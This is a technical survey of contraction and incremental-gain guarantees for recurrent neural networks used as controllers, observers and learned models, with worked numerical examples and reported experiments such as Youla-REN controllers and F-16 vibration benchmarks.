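The added oscillations raised the LSTM controller's acceleration almost sixfold and the REN controller's by half, but the LSTM followed the planned positions more closely, even when disturbed. The oscillations included one at 5 Hz, close to the frequency at which the LSTM had been most sensitive. Because the LSTM lacks both the contraction guarantee and the gain bound, and also differs in architecture, the comparison cannot show how much of the REN's smaller increase in acceleration came from the gain bound. Testing a contracting REN without a prescribed gain would have helped separate these causes.

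The proved bounds compare two encoder runs on two given measurement histories, and the bound on torque also assumes that the arm follows the same motion in both. On the real robot, a change in the predicted torque alters the motion, which produces new measurements for the encoder. Schulze and colleagues note that their result does not establish stability or tracking accuracy for this feedback loop.

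## A contracting network inside a feedback loop

In a control system, the model's output acts on a machine, and measurements of the machine become the model's next input. Two copies of the model that start in different states produce different outputs, so they receive different inputs from then on. The contraction guarantee assumes identical inputs, so it does not cover this case.

The linear model x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + u(t) is contracting with α = 0.5 and K = 1. If feedback sets the input to u(t) = 0.8x(t), the model follows x(t+1) = 1.3x(t) and diverges. Two copies that start 0.1 apart are 1.38 apart after ten steps. With u(t) = 0.4x(t), the loop follows x(t+1) = 0.9x(t), and the copies are 0.035 apart after ten steps. The model is the same in both cases, so a proof about the model alone cannot establish whether the loop is stable.

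*Local Dynamics in Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) makes the point that if a network receives its own output as an input, stability with that feedback connection cut does not guarantee stability with it in place.

A recurrent network can switch from external input to its own output between training and use. An echo state network has fixed random recurrent weights, and training adjusts only its output layer. In *Stability analysis of chaotic systems from data* (2022), such a network receives recorded data at every step during training and can then run on its own predictions. If the recorded system is chaotic, a network that imitates it well cannot be contracting while it runs on its own predictions, because nearby trajectories of a chaotic system separate.

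### Recurrent language models that read their own output

A recurrent language model reads a text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time and predicts the next token from its state. *Stable Recurrent Models* (Miller and Hardt, 2019) calls such a model stable if the update shrinks the distance between any two states by a fixed factor when both receive the same token. This is contraction with K = 1. When Miller and Hardt trained language models under this constraint, simple recurrent networks predicted words about as well as unconstrained ones, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 143.5 against 146.7, but constrained LSTMs did worse, at 113.2 against 95.7.

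In those tests, the models read existing text. When a model generates text, each token it produces becomes its next input, so copies in different states may produce different tokens and then receive different inputs. Suppose a toy model has two tokens, +1 and −1, and its state follows x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + token. It produces +1 when its state is zero or above and −1 otherwise. A copy that starts at 0.1 produces +1 forever and its state approaches 2, while a copy that starts at −0.1 produces −1 forever and its state approaches −2. If both copies had read the same text, their states would have been less than 0.0002 apart after ten steps.

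Miller and Hardt also prove that a stable model has no long-term memory, meaning its state depends almost entirely on its most recent inputs. In the toy model, the last eight tokens determine the state to within 0.01. This remains true while the model generates text, but the starting state still has a permanent effect, because each token the model writes leads it to write the same token again. If two copies with different starting states produce identical text from some point on, their states converge, but contraction does not guarantee that their texts will ever agree.

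### The small-gain condition

The usual way to restore a guarantee is to add an assumption about the rest of the loop. Let γ be the incremental gain of the model, and μ the incremental gain of whatever turns the model's output into its next input. The small-gain condition requires γ·μ < 1, so that a difference between two copies of the system shrinks each time it goes around the loop.

In the linear example, the gain from input to state is 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. The feedback u = 0.8x has a gain of 0.8, so the product is 1.6 and the condition fails. For u = 0.4x the product is 0.8 and the condition holds. In that second case, let X be the square root of the sum of squared state differences over all steps, U the same quantity for the input differences, and D the initial distance. The initial distance adds at most 1.155D to X, so X ≤ 2U + 1.155D. Since U = 0.4X, this gives X ≤ 0.8X + 1.155D, so X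 ≤ 5.8D. The actual value of X is about 2.3D. Because X is finite over unlimited time, the state differences must shrink to zero.

The condition also covers loops in which both the plant and the controller have internal state. Take the plant x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + u(t) and the controller q(t+1) = 0.5q(t) + x(t) with output u(t) = c·q(t). Both are contracting with α = 0.5 for any c. At c = 0.2 the product of the gains is 0.8, and the larger eigenvalue of the loop is about 0.95. At c = 0.4 the product is 1.6, the eigenvalue is about 1.13, and the loop diverges. Two contracting systems can therefore form an unstable loop, and a designer who aims to make the controller contracting may not notice the instability.

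The small-gain condition is sufficient but not necessary for stability, because it ignores the direction of the feedback. With u = −0.8x the product of the gains is still 1.6, yet the loop follows x(t+1) = −0.3x(t) and converges quickly. The condition also requires both gains to be finite, so it cannot apply to the toy language model, whose output jumps from −1 to +1 after an arbitrarily small change of state, or directly to a plant that is unstable on its own.

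### A network that receives only prediction errors

The Youla construction avoids most of this difficulty by changing what the network receives. It starts from a base controller that already stabilizes the plant. An observer, which is a model that receives the same control inputs as the plant, predicts the plant's measurements. The network takes the measured output minus the predicted output as its input, and adds its own output to the base controller's command. *React to Surprises*, by Barbara and colleagues, is named after these prediction errors.

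The reason this works is easiest to see for the plant x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + u(t) + w(t), where w is an unknown disturbance. The plant is already stable, so the base controller can be zero, and the observer is x̂(t+1) = 0.5x̂(t) + u(t). Subtracting the two equations gives e(t+1) = 0.5e(t) + w(t) for the prediction error e = x − x̂. The control input cancels, so the network's output cannot affect its later inputs. This turns the loop through the network into a chain, in which the disturbance determines the prediction error, the error determines the network's output, and that output drives the plant. A chain of contracting systems is contracting if each has a finite gain.

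The feedback u(t) = 0.8e(t) has the same gain that made the first loop diverge, but here all differences eventually shrink by about half at each step. The same holds for u(t) = 100e(t), although a prediction error of 1 then moves the plant's state by about 100 at the next step. The construction guarantees convergence but does not limit the size of the transient.

Barbara and colleagues state that, for linear plants, any contracting network with a finite gain yields a contracting loop with a finite gain. They also state the converse, that any controller that achieves such a loop can be written as a base controller plus a contracting network of this kind. The plant may be unstable and the sensors may measure only part of its state, as long as a linear base controller and observer exist. The observer then uses the measurements to correct its state estimate instead of running without them.

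They prove the same two statements for nonlinear plants when the controller measures the full state and has an exact model. The prediction can then start from the last measured state, so the prediction error is exactly the last disturbance. The loop of plant and base controller must also be contracting and have a finite gain.

When the network is a REN, both theorems extend its direct parameterization to the whole loop, so an optimizer can search over controllers without leaving the stable ones. Barbara and colleagues call the combination a Youla-REN.

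### A counterexample and the property that survives

In the remaining case, the plant is nonlinear and its observer has to estimate the state. The construction can then lose contraction, as a one-dimensional example in *React to Surprises* shows. With the reference signal set to zero, the plant is x(t+1) = 0.5|x(t)| + u(t) + w(t), which is contracting with α = 0.5. The observer is a copy of the plant without the disturbance, x̂(t+1) = 0.5|x̂(t)| + u(t). The network computes u = min(2.5 − 5e, 0), where e = x − x̂. It has no memory, so it is trivially contracting, and its gain is 5. Every part satisfies the construction's requirements.

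Two copies of the loop with the same equations and the same constant disturbance, w = 2, can start from different states and never converge to each other. If x starts at 0 and x̂ at −1, the plant's state settles at about −1.44. If x starts at −1 and x̂ at 0, the plant's state ends up cycling through three values, about 6.31, −0.92 and −9.33.

The cause is the absolute value. The prediction error follows e(t+1) = 0.5|x(t)| − 0.5|x̂(t)| + w(t), and the first two terms do not reduce to 0.5e(t) when x or x̂ is negative. The next error then depends on x̂ as well as e, and x̂ depends on the network's past output. In the linear plant, the next error depended only on e and w, so there was no loop. The example also depends on the choice of observer. The sensor measures x exactly, so an observer that restarted from the measured state at every step would make the error equal to w, and the theorem for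 fully measured plants would apply.

Although the copies stay apart, they do not diverge. Each step shrinks the size of the prediction error to half or less, and the disturbance then adds at most 2, so the error can never settle outside the range from −4 to 4, whatever the network does. An input to the network of limited size gives an output of limited size, and that keeps the plant's state bounded too. Barbara and colleagues turn this into a weaker property, which they call d-tube contraction. For two copies of the loop with the same known inputs and the same disturbances, it guarantees

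|Δχ(t)| ≤ κ·α^t + γ₁·(largest disturbance so far),

where χ is the combined state of plant, observer, base controller and network, κ depends on the starting states, and γ₁ is a constant. The first term fades, as in contraction. The second does not fade while disturbances continue, so the copies are only certain to end up within a tube whose radius is proportional to the disturbance. Without disturbances, all copies converge. If the observer also starts with the correct state, the loop is contracting in the original sense.

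The tube property requires that the base loop and the observer be contracting with finite gains, and that the observer reproduce the plant exactly when there is no disturbance. A loop with this property responds smoothly to signals the observer receives, such as a planned path, but a slightly different disturbance may lead to a quite different trajectory within the tube.

Gokhale and colleagues reach a related conclusion in *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory*, for continuous time and without disturbances. They assume that a controller with access to the full state would make the plant contracting, and that a contracting observer estimates the state. When the controller uses the estimate instead, the loop has one resting point and every trajectory converges to it exponentially, even though the loop as a whole need not be contracting. An initial estimation error can temporarily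 push the plant away from that point. If the controller and observer both converge at rate 1, and the product of the controller's sensitivity and the plant's sensitivity to its input is 10, an estimation error of 1 can move the state by up to 3.7.

### When the observer's model is wrong

All these results assume that the observer's model matches the plant. If it doesn't, the control input no longer cancels out of the prediction error, and the feedback loop closes again. Suppose the true plant is x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + 1.2u(t), while the observer uses x̂(t+1) = 0.5x̂(t) + u(t). The prediction error then follows e(t+1) = 0.5e(t) + 0.2u(t). If the network computes u = g·e, each step multiplies the error by 0.5 + 0.2g, which is below 1 only for gains g under 2.5. A gain of 100, which was harmless with an exact model, multiplies the error by 20.5.

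Pries and Ryll (2025), in *Learning Robust Agile Flight Control with Stability Guarantees*, face this problem with a quadrotor drone. Their controller adds a REN to a conventional flight controller, and the REN receives the difference between the drone's state and the state that a physical model predicted one step earlier. Their stability argument assumes an exact model and bounded disturbances that do not depend on the drone's state. They point out that a modelling error adds a term that depends on the control input, and that this feedback through the network could destabilize the drone, so the REN's gain must be limited.

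The limit follows from applying the small-gain condition only to the part of the loop that the mismatch reopens. In the example, the path from u to e has a gain of 0.2/(1 − 0.5) = 0.4, which again gives g < 2.5. This limit is usually much milder than the one from applying the condition to the raw measurements, because a small modelling error gives the path from the network's output to the prediction error a low gain. Barbara and colleagues refine the test with filters that allow the network a higher gain at frequencies where the mismatch matters less.

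### Unstable loops that look stable during training

A common alternative is residual learning, in which the network also adds a correction to a stabilizing base controller but receives the raw measurements. Barbara and colleagues compared the two arrangements with a REN in both, so the network was contracting either way. The plant was an unstable linear system with two states and one noisy measurement, a classic test case because its optimal controller can be arbitrarily close to instability. They trained with ten random seeds on simulated runs of 100 seconds in steps of 0.01 seconds.

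The Youla-REN controllers converged smoothly to nearly the best possible cost. The residual controllers never came close to it, and training repeatedly produced unstable ones, for instance at epoch 687 of one run. Longer simulations showed that the controllers from epochs 1,500 and 4,000 of the same run were also unstable, even though they had a lower cost than the base controller over the 100 seconds used for training.

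Slow instabilities are easy to miss in training. A deviation that grows by 0.01% per step becomes 2.7 times larger over the 10,000 steps of a training run, which noise can hide, but about 22,000 times larger over ten such runs. A training loss that covers only 100 seconds penalizes it very little.

A second experiment used a cart balancing a ten-metre pole whose mass could be anywhere between 0.14 and 0.35 kg, so the observer's model was usually wrong. The comparison network was an LSTM, which has no contraction guarantee, and it took raw measurements as input. The LSTM controllers often became unstable during training. One that closely followed the Youla-REN's trajectories within the training horizon diverged afterwards when the pole was light. The Youla-REN, whose gain was limited by the small-gain test, stayed stable across the whole range of masses and performed nearly as well as a conventional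 controller that knew the mass.

The team also built a residual controller with a REN whose gain was low enough for the small-gain theorem to guarantee stability. It was stable but performed much worse than the Youla-REN. The small-gain condition limited its REN to a gain of 0.15, against 1.7 for the Youla-REN, and the filter in front of its REN amplified 20 times less. Together, these differences meant that the network in the Youla arrangement could be more than 200 times as sensitive to its input. The experiments are all simulations with linearized equations for the cart, but they separate the two causes of success fairly well. A contracting network on raw measurements gave unstable loops, and guaranteeing stability for that arrangement left the network too weak to help.

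### Imitating a stable expert on a stable plant

Many robot controllers learn from demonstrations. An expert operates the plant, and a network learns to reproduce the expert's action in each recorded state. Errors can compound, because a small mistake moves the plant to a state missing from the demonstrations, where the network may make a larger mistake. This may happen even if the plant and the expert's loop are both stable.

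Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that imitation error can grow exponentially with the number of steps even when the plant is stable both without feedback and with the expert. Their stability assumption is stronger than contraction alone, since it also requires the effect of every input difference to fade exponentially. They construct a family of tasks on which a learner can match the expert's actions on the expert's own states to within an average error ε, which shrinks with more demonstrations. But for any learning method that returns a smooth policy without memory, some task in the family produces an error of at least a constant times 1.05^H·ε when the policy runs for H steps. The factor 1.05^H is about 11 at 50 steps and about 130 at 100. The growth continues up to a ceiling that depends on how steep and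 how curved the policy may be.

The core of the proof is a pair of plants with two state variables each. For one choice of parameters, their matrices are

A₁ = [1.2, 0.3; −0.3, 0.6] and A₂ = [−0.95, 0.3; 0, 0.6].

Both plants are stable. The first has a repeated eigenvalue of 0.9, and the second has eigenvalues of −0.95 and 0.6. Each plant's expert adds a command that cancels the plant's first row, and the two loops then behave identically. The first state variable becomes 0 in one step, and the second is multiplied by 0.6 at each step. The demonstrations start with the first variable at 0, so it stays there, and it is impossible to tell from the recordings which plant produced them.

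A learner that copies the expert on these recordings still has to choose a response to the first variable, say a times its value. On the first plant, this variable is then multiplied by 1.2 + a at each step, so stability requires a between −2.2 and −0.2. On the second plant, the multiplier is −0.95 + a, so stability requires a between −0.05 and 1.95. No value satisfies both, and even the best compromise, a = −0.125, makes the variable grow in magnitude by 7.5% per step on both plants. A policy that always outputs zero would be stable on both, but it would not imitate the expert. The full construction adds a second region of the state space where the expert's actions are hard to learn exactly. The learner's unavoidable error there pushes the first variable slightly away from zero, after which it grows.

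The policies in this theorem are functions of the current state, so they contract automatically, and their contraction gives no protection. The missing premise is that the loop formed by the plant and the learned policy is stable. Simchowitz and colleagues show that if this loop satisfies the same stability condition, the error stays within a fixed multiple of the training error for any horizon. That multiple is 30 when the overshoot constant is 1, the rate is 0.9 and the policy's output changes by at most one unit per unit of state.

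The lower bound also depends on two other premises. The first is that the learner does not know the plant's equations, since otherwise it could consider only policies that stabilize the plant. The second is that the policy is smooth and memoryless, and that any random noise it adds does not depend on the state. In experiments on the hard example, ordinary imitation got worse in operation while its error on held-out demonstrations kept falling. Random actions did better than every learned policy because their effects die out in a stable plant. Diffusion policies, which sample actions from a distribution that varies with the state, reduced the errors, and predicting several actions at a time reduced them further.

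That practice is called action chunking. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that it prevents deviations from growing exponentially if the chunks are long enough and the plant is stable without feedback. While a chunk runs, the plant receives a fixed sequence of inputs, which is the situation that contraction describes, and earlier deviations have time to fade before the policy reacts to them. However, the policy cannot respond to a disturbance until the next chunk begins. The stability assumption is realistic for many robot arms, where a fast low-level controller already drives the arm to each commanded position.

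If the plant may be unstable without feedback, choosing a different policy does not help. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the error can then double at every step for any learning method, including ones that return policies with memory, such as contracting recurrent networks. The result needs a state with enough dimensions, about 43 for a horizon of 100 steps. Zhang and colleagues show that changing the demonstrations prevents this exponential growth. They add random noise to some of the expert's actions and record how the expert corrects for it. In the pair of plants above, such noise would move the first variable away from zero, and the recordings would show which correction the plant needs. The noise does not have to explore every direction equally, and one round of data collection is enough.

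### Certifying the whole loop

A more direct approach is to prove contraction for the plant and controller as one system. The controller then does not need to be contracting by itself, and no small-gain condition has to hold. The verification methods of Davydov and Harapanahalli and colleagues do this for feedforward network controllers, and the proof covers a chosen box of states.

Harapanahalli and colleagues put the certificate into the training objective, so the optimizer directly reduces violations of the conditions the proof requires. If the plant's equations are linear in the control input and the metric satisfies an extra symmetry condition, the trained network also provides a controller that can follow any planned trajectory the plant can execute. The controller takes the network's output at the actual state, subtracts its output at the planned state, and adds the planned command.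 This takes two evaluations of the network per step, whereas earlier methods had to solve for a shortest path under the metric at run time.

Every added state variable doubles the number of matrices to check, which was 1,024 for the drone. A recurrent controller adds its own state to the plant's, so a network with only 20 state variables would raise the number to about a billion.

The method in *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (Wang, Seiler and colleagues, 2026) can handle much larger networks when the plant is linear. The loop consists of a linear plant, a deep feedforward network, and an uncertain component that represents effects such as delays or unmodelled dynamics. A recurrent network fits this format if its linear state equation counts as part of the plant. The certificate proves that any two trajectories of the loop approach each other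 when there is no external input, and it bounds the incremental gain from external inputs to a chosen output.

A joint certificate can prove contraction where the small-gain test fails, as in the loop x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) − 0.8·tanh(x(t)). The plant has a gain of 2 and the feedback a gain of 0.8, so their product is 1.6, above the small-gain limit of 1. But tanh has a slope between 0 and 1, so the slope of the whole right-hand side lies between −0.3 and 0.5, and the loop is contracting. The matrix test from the standard contraction proof confirms this. With P = 1 and a multiplier λ of 0.4 on the slope condition, the change in squared distance between two trajectories is at most −0.75Δx² − 0.16Δw², where w is the output of tanh. The test succeeds because it treats the plant and the network together and so keeps the sign of the feedback.

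The full joint test is difficult for large networks because its matrix has a row for every neuron. For a network with ten layers of 256 neurons and 20 rows for everything else, that means 2,580 rows. The small-gain test needs only 276 because it replaces the network with a single number. The method of Wang and colleagues needs 532 because it keeps only the last two layers in the final matrix and summarizes the earlier ones with a fast layer-by-layer calculation. This method includes small gain as a special case and improves on it by adjusting the summary over several rounds. Its bounds are still conservative, and how conservative depends on the calculation chosen for the early layers.

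Convergence between trajectories also guarantees slightly less here than it does for a contracting model with constant input. Wang and colleagues give an example in which trajectories approach one another but do not all settle at a common point, and they prove that a common limit exists if at least one trajectory converges. The certificate covers every uncertain component that satisfies the stated constraints, but an engineer still has to show that the real machine's deviations from the linear plant satisfy them.

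## Contraction and accuracy

Contraction can be proved from a model's equations without any information about the system it represents, so a contraction guarantee does not show that the model is accurate. For example, the model x(t+1) = 0, y(t) = 0 is contracting with α = 0, because any two trajectories coincide after one step, and its incremental gain is also zero. But it is wrong about every system whose output is not zero.

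Manchester and colleagues make the same distinction when they explain why they constrain learned models. The constraints keep a model well-behaved whatever data it was trained on, but its accuracy depends on the data being representative, which the designer can only hope for.

### How one-step errors add up

Contraction does help with accuracy when something else limits the model's one-step error. If the model and the real system have the same state variables, the one-step error ρ is the largest difference between their next states when both start from the same state and receive the same input.

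If the model runs for many steps on its own predictions, its error e(t) grows from two sources. The model starts each step from a state that is already off by e(t), and it then makes a new error of up to ρ. If the model's update multiplies the distance between two states by at most L, then e(t+1) ≤ L·e(t) + ρ. Starting from the correct state, the error after t steps is at most ρ·(1 + L + … + L^(t−1)). For ρ = 0.01, this gives:

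| Factor L | Bound after 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.065 | 0.099 | 0.100 |
| 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1.1 | 0.16 | 11.6 | 1,378 |

With L = 0.9, the error bound stays below 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.1 at every step. With L = 1.1, it reaches 11.6 after 50 steps, even though each step is just as accurate. The actual error can approach the 0.1 limit. If the real system follows x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + 0.01 and the model omits the 0.01, the system converges to 0.1 and the model converges to 0.

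For a contracting model with an overshoot constant K above 1, the long-run error is at most K·ρ/(1 − α). This is the disturbance bound again, because the real system behaves like the model plus a disturbance of at most ρ at every step. The bound also holds for a model that always returns zero. That model's long-run error is at most ρ, but ρ is then the size of the largest state the real system reaches.

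People who train world models, networks that predict how an environment responds to actions, use the same calculation. *SJEPA* (2026) derives the bound for a learned model and concludes that long predictions need their own tests, because they can diverge even when the one-step error is small. According to *Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026), factors above 1 are normal in control tasks with chaotic dynamics or with robots that touch objects. Its network is trained to predict a distant state directly, which avoids the repeated multiplication but may be harder to learn. The paper leaves open whether direct prediction has any advantage when L is below 1.

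Expansion and accuracy can also change independently in trained models. Bhand and Joshi (2026), in *Multi-Horizon Consistency as Geometry*, trained video and control models with different weights on a term that penalizes errors several steps ahead. They measured the factor by which 20 steps of the model multiply the distance between two sampled states, and took the 95th percentile. On videos of moving digits, raising the weight from 0 to 0.2 lowered this factor from about 5 to 1.04 and the prediction error from 0.365 to 0.177. At higher weights, the factor varied between 1.01 and 1.12 while the error stayed at 0.177. On the cart-pole task, the factor stayed near 3 at every weight, but the error still fell. These factors come from samples, so a value below 1 would not prove contraction.

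### Where the one-step error has to be small

The bound requires ρ to hold at every state and input the real system encounters, but training usually minimizes an average over recorded data, and ρ can be much larger than that average. Suppose the real system follows x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + u(t) when x(t) is at most 1, with an extra term 0.4·(x(t) − 1) when x(t) is above 1. An engineer records data with inputs between −0.5 and 0.5, which keep the state between −1 and 1. The engineer then fits the model x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + u(t), which matches every recording exactly.

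If the input is later held at 1, the real system settles at 6 and the model at 2, although both are contracting. The model's one-step error at x = 6 is 0.4·5 = 2, and 2/(1 − 0.5) = 4, which is exactly the gap between the two steady states.

A contracting model does avoid one common kind of failure outside the training data. *SkyJEPA* (2026), a paper on predicting quadrotor flight, describes how each step of a long prediction evaluates the model at a state that earlier errors have shifted away from the true one. Dhingra and San (2026), in *Stabilizing Autoregressive Forecasts in Chaotic Systems via Multi-Rate Latent Recurrence*, explain that this is damaging because the network receives true states during training but its own predictions during forecasting, and those predictions drift away from anything in the training data. Their baseline network lost track of Lorenz-96, a standard chaotic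 test system, after 58 steps. Their design, which adds memory at several time scales, kept its forecasts correlated with the truth for all 100 steps of the test.

At each step, the derivation of the bound adds the model's one-step error at the real system's state. Contraction shrinks the existing gap between that state and the model's own, even where the model has no training data. A contracting model therefore needs a small one-step error only at states the real system visits. But the real system may visit states missing from the training data, as in the example above. A controller that acts on the model's predictions can also send it there, much as a small imitation error leads a robot to states missing from its demonstrations.

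Recorded errors can give a value of ρ if we assume a limit on how fast the real system's response can vary. Suppose a unit change in state or input changes the true next state by at most M and the model's next state by at most L. Then at a distance h from a data point, the one-step error is at most the error at that point plus (L + M)·h. With an error of 0.01 at the data points, h = 0.02, L = 0.9 and M = 1.1, ρ is at most 0.05. The value of M must come from knowledge of the real system, not from the model. The data also have to be dense, and for a system with ten state variables, a grid with 20 points per axis has about 10^13 points.

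### When contraction forces an error

If the real system is not contracting, a contracting model may be unable to match it. The plant x(t+1) = 1.5x(t) − 0.5x(t)³ has no input, and it has stable equilibria at −1 and 1 and an unstable one at 0. A trajectory that starts at 0.1 reaches 0.998 after eight steps, and one that starts at −0.1 reaches −0.998.

Without input, a contracting model settles at the same state from every start. If the correct final state is −1 for some starts and 1 for others, the model's final error is at least 1 for one of these groups, because the distances from any point to −1 and 1 add up to at least 2. More data or a larger network cannot remove this error. The same limit applies to a model with many internal state variables and a continuous output map, since its output also settles at a single value.

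A contracting model can have modest one-step errors and a much larger long-run error. The model x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) is off by only 0.1 at the plant's resting points and by at most about 0.25 between them. But if both start at the resting point 1, the plant stays there while the model decays to 0, so the long-run error is 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1. Slower contraction only delays this error. With 0.99 instead of 0.9, the one-step error at the resting points falls to 0.01, but the long-run error is 0.01/(1 − 0.99), still 1. After 20 steps the slower model is off by only 0.18, so a short test could easily miss the problem.

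Plants with several resting states are common, and engineers sometimes design for them. *Contraction and k-contraction in Lurie systems with applications to networked systems* (2022) gives the example of Hopfield networks used as associative memories, where each resting state stores a pattern. Such a network is not contracting in any norm. The paper uses a weaker property, 2-contraction, which requires areas but not distances to shrink and so allows several resting states. A contracting model without input also cannot reproduce a system that keeps oscillating without input. Manchester and colleagues mention a related property, transverse contraction, that permits such cycles.

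### Observers that receive measurements

The argument about the two resting states applies to a model without input. An observer receives measurements of the plant, which can differ between the two states. Suppose a sensor gives only the sign of x, as y = 1 or y = −1, and the observer follows x̂(t+1) = 0.5x̂(t) + 0.5y(t). This observer is contracting with α = 0.5, and it settles at 1 if the plant rests at 1 and at −1 if the plant rests at −1. Contraction requires only that copies with the same inputs converge, and observers of plants in different states receive different measurements.

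The measurements must contain the missing information, though. If the sensor measured x² instead, it would read 1 at both resting points, and no observer could tell them apart.

Revay and colleagues prove a general result for contracting observers. An observer is correct if, given the true state and the matching measurement, it returns the true next state. The plant's real trajectory is then one of the observer's own possible trajectories, and contraction makes all the others converge to it. An observer that is correct only up to a one-step error ρ has a long-run error of at most

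2ρ/(1 − α) · √(λmax/λmin),

where λmax and λmin are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the metric P. The square root is the overshoot constant K. The result assumes that there are no disturbances or sensor noise.

The factor 2 appears in this formula because α bounds the squared distance. Let a be the rate on distance, so that α = a². Each step multiplies the P-weighted error by at most a and adds at most ρ·√λmax, so the long-run error is at most K·ρ/(1 − a), as before. Since 1 − a² = (1 − a)(1 + a), the published bound is 2/(1 + a) times this one, which makes it slightly larger when a is close to 1. For a = 0.9, ρ = 0.01 and K = 4, the two bounds are 0.40 and 0.42. Using α = 0.9 instead of 0.81 in the published formula would give 0.80.

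Revay and colleagues contrast this with the traditional observer, which runs a copy of the plant's equations and corrects it using the latest measurement. Such an observer is correct by design, but it can be difficult to prove that it converges from every starting state. An observer built from a REN always converges, but training may leave it incorrect. The designer therefore still has to bound ρ over all the plant's states and inputs, which a low average training loss does not do.

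The observer was tested on a simulated reaction-diffusion equation, a type of equation that describes processes such as combustion. The state is a quantity that varies along a line, represented by its values at 51 points. At each point, the reaction pushes the value towards 0 if it is below one half and towards 1 if it is above, while diffusion evens out neighbouring values. The observer knew the values at the two ends of the line and measured the value at the centre. It was a recurrent equilibrium network (REN) with 51 state variables and 200 neurons, trained to predict the next state from a simulation of 100,000 time steps with randomly varying end values.

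In the test, the plant started at 1 everywhere and the observer at 0. The observer's error quickly fell to near zero, and it kept tracking the plant. The team also simulated the exact equations from 0 without the measurement, and this simulation did not converge to the plant's state. It had no one-step error but could not correct its wrong starting state, whereas the REN observer was only approximate but could use the measurement to recover. Because the test data came from the same simulator as the training data, the experiment does not show how the observer would perform on a real process that departs from the equations.

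### Accuracy on benchmarks

Contracting networks can be as accurate as ordinary ones on real measurements. In 2021, Revay and colleagues tested RENs on a public benchmark of vibrations in an F-16 fighter aircraft, recorded by three accelerometers while a shaker mounted on a wing excited the airframe. The benchmark has seven experiments at different amplitudes, each with 73,728 samples. The team trained on four and tested on three. Every network had about 118,000 parameters.

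The table shows results for acyclic RENs. The test error is the size of the prediction error relative to that of the measured signal. The team estimated sensitivity by using an optimizer to search for small input changes with the largest effect on the output, so the measured gain is a lower bound on the true gain.

| Guaranteed bound on gain | Largest gain found | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.8 | 30.0% |
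| 20 | 17.5 | 25.7% |
| 40 | 36.7 | 20.1% |
| 60 | 44.9 | 18.5% |
| 100 | 60.6 | 17.2% |
| None | 91.0 | 16.2% |

All six rows have the same contraction guarantee, but the error nearly doubles from the bottom row to the top. The tightest gain limits prevent the network from responding as strongly as the airframe does. An earlier contracting architecture, also without a prescribed gain, had an error of 24%, so architecture also affects the error.

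RENs with loose or no gain bounds were slightly more accurate than an LSTM of similar size. RENs were also less sensitive to input changes than an ordinary recurrent network, typically by a factor of about 10 on the F-16 benchmark and about 100 on a second benchmark, an electronic circuit. In one test, the team searched for a small disturbance to the F-16 input that would change each network's output as much as possible. The ordinary recurrent network and the LSTM amplified their disturbances by factors of 290 or more, while two RENs with guaranteed bounds did so by factors of 37 and 8.6.

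An airframe's vibrations die out, so a model that forgets its starting state suits it well. The good result is only weak evidence of how well a REN would model a plant with several resting states.

In 2025, Barbara and colleagues repeated the F-16 and reaction-diffusion tests with their faster R2DN architecture and the same experimental setup. Both the R2DN and the REN were contracting, without a prescribed gain. The R2DN was slightly less accurate than the REN on the F-16 data but more accurate as an observer in the reaction-diffusion test. Barbara and colleagues do not explain why the order changed, and they leave open which kinds of nonlinear behaviour each architecture captures best.

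They also fitted networks of increasing size to a one-dimensional function to measure how the time to compute gradients grows with accuracy. It rose about five times as steeply for RENs as for R2DNs. The function's slope with respect to the state stayed below about 0.9, so a contracting model could match it. If the slope had exceeded 1, a network whose trajectories must get closer in Euclidean distance at every step could not have reduced its error below a certain level, however large the network was.

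### Recovering a hidden state

A REN observer's state directly estimates the plant's state. Many recurrent networks instead have an abstract internal state, and a second network, the decoder, computes the quantity of interest from it. *Provable State Estimation with Recurrent Models* describes what such a design needs besides contraction.

The theory starts in continuous time, where the internal state z receives the measurements and any two copies of z converge at a rate κ that the designer can adjust. If κ is large enough compared with how fast the plant changes, z converges to a value T(x) that depends only on the plant's current state x. Contraction ensures this convergence, but it does not ensure that different plant states give different values of T(x). For example, a contracting network that ignores its measurements has the same T(x) for every x, so the decoder cannot recover x.

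The paper proves that x can be recovered from T(x) under further conditions:

- The measurement and its first ℓ time derivatives determine the plant's state. For a moving object with a position sensor, ℓ = 1 is enough, since the first derivative gives the velocity.
- The internal state has at least p·(ℓ + 1) variables, where p is the number of measured quantities.
- Different measurements affect the internal state differently, and a certain matrix built from the network's local slopes has full rank, which almost all networks satisfy.
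- The rate κ is above some minimum value.

With an ideal decoder and no noise, the estimate then converges exponentially to the true state. For any desired accuracy, a large enough neural decoder exists. The result also holds in discrete time if the time steps are short enough.

Faster convergence can increase the decoder's sensitivity in proportion to κ^ℓ. The bound on the error from sensor noise can grow at the same rate, so if ℓ = 3, doubling κ multiplies that bound by eight. The upper bound on the decoder's size also grows, roughly as (κ^ℓ/ε)^m, where ε is the accuracy and m is the number of internal variables. The theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them.

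The paper tests the second point on a simulated oscillator whose amplitude depends on an unknown constant. The network receives measurements of the oscillator's position and has to estimate the constant. The researchers trained 144 networks, one for each combination of six values of κ, eight decoder widths and three random seeds. At every width, the long-run error fell as κ rose to about 2 and then increased again, so the networks that contracted fastest were not the most accurate. Wider decoders reduced the error, and larger κ made the estimate settle sooner.

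The second experiment used a real service robot that estimates its position from wheel and motion sensors, with errors that accumulate as it drives. The team trained two kinds of recurrent network to correct these errors, a standard GRU and a "Contracting GRU", using about 22 km of driving in three buildings. A laser-based positioning system provided the targets during training only. They trained each network five times and tested it in a building that was not in the training data. Both were much more accurate than the raw readings. The contracting network was the more accurate of the two, and its results varied less between runs.

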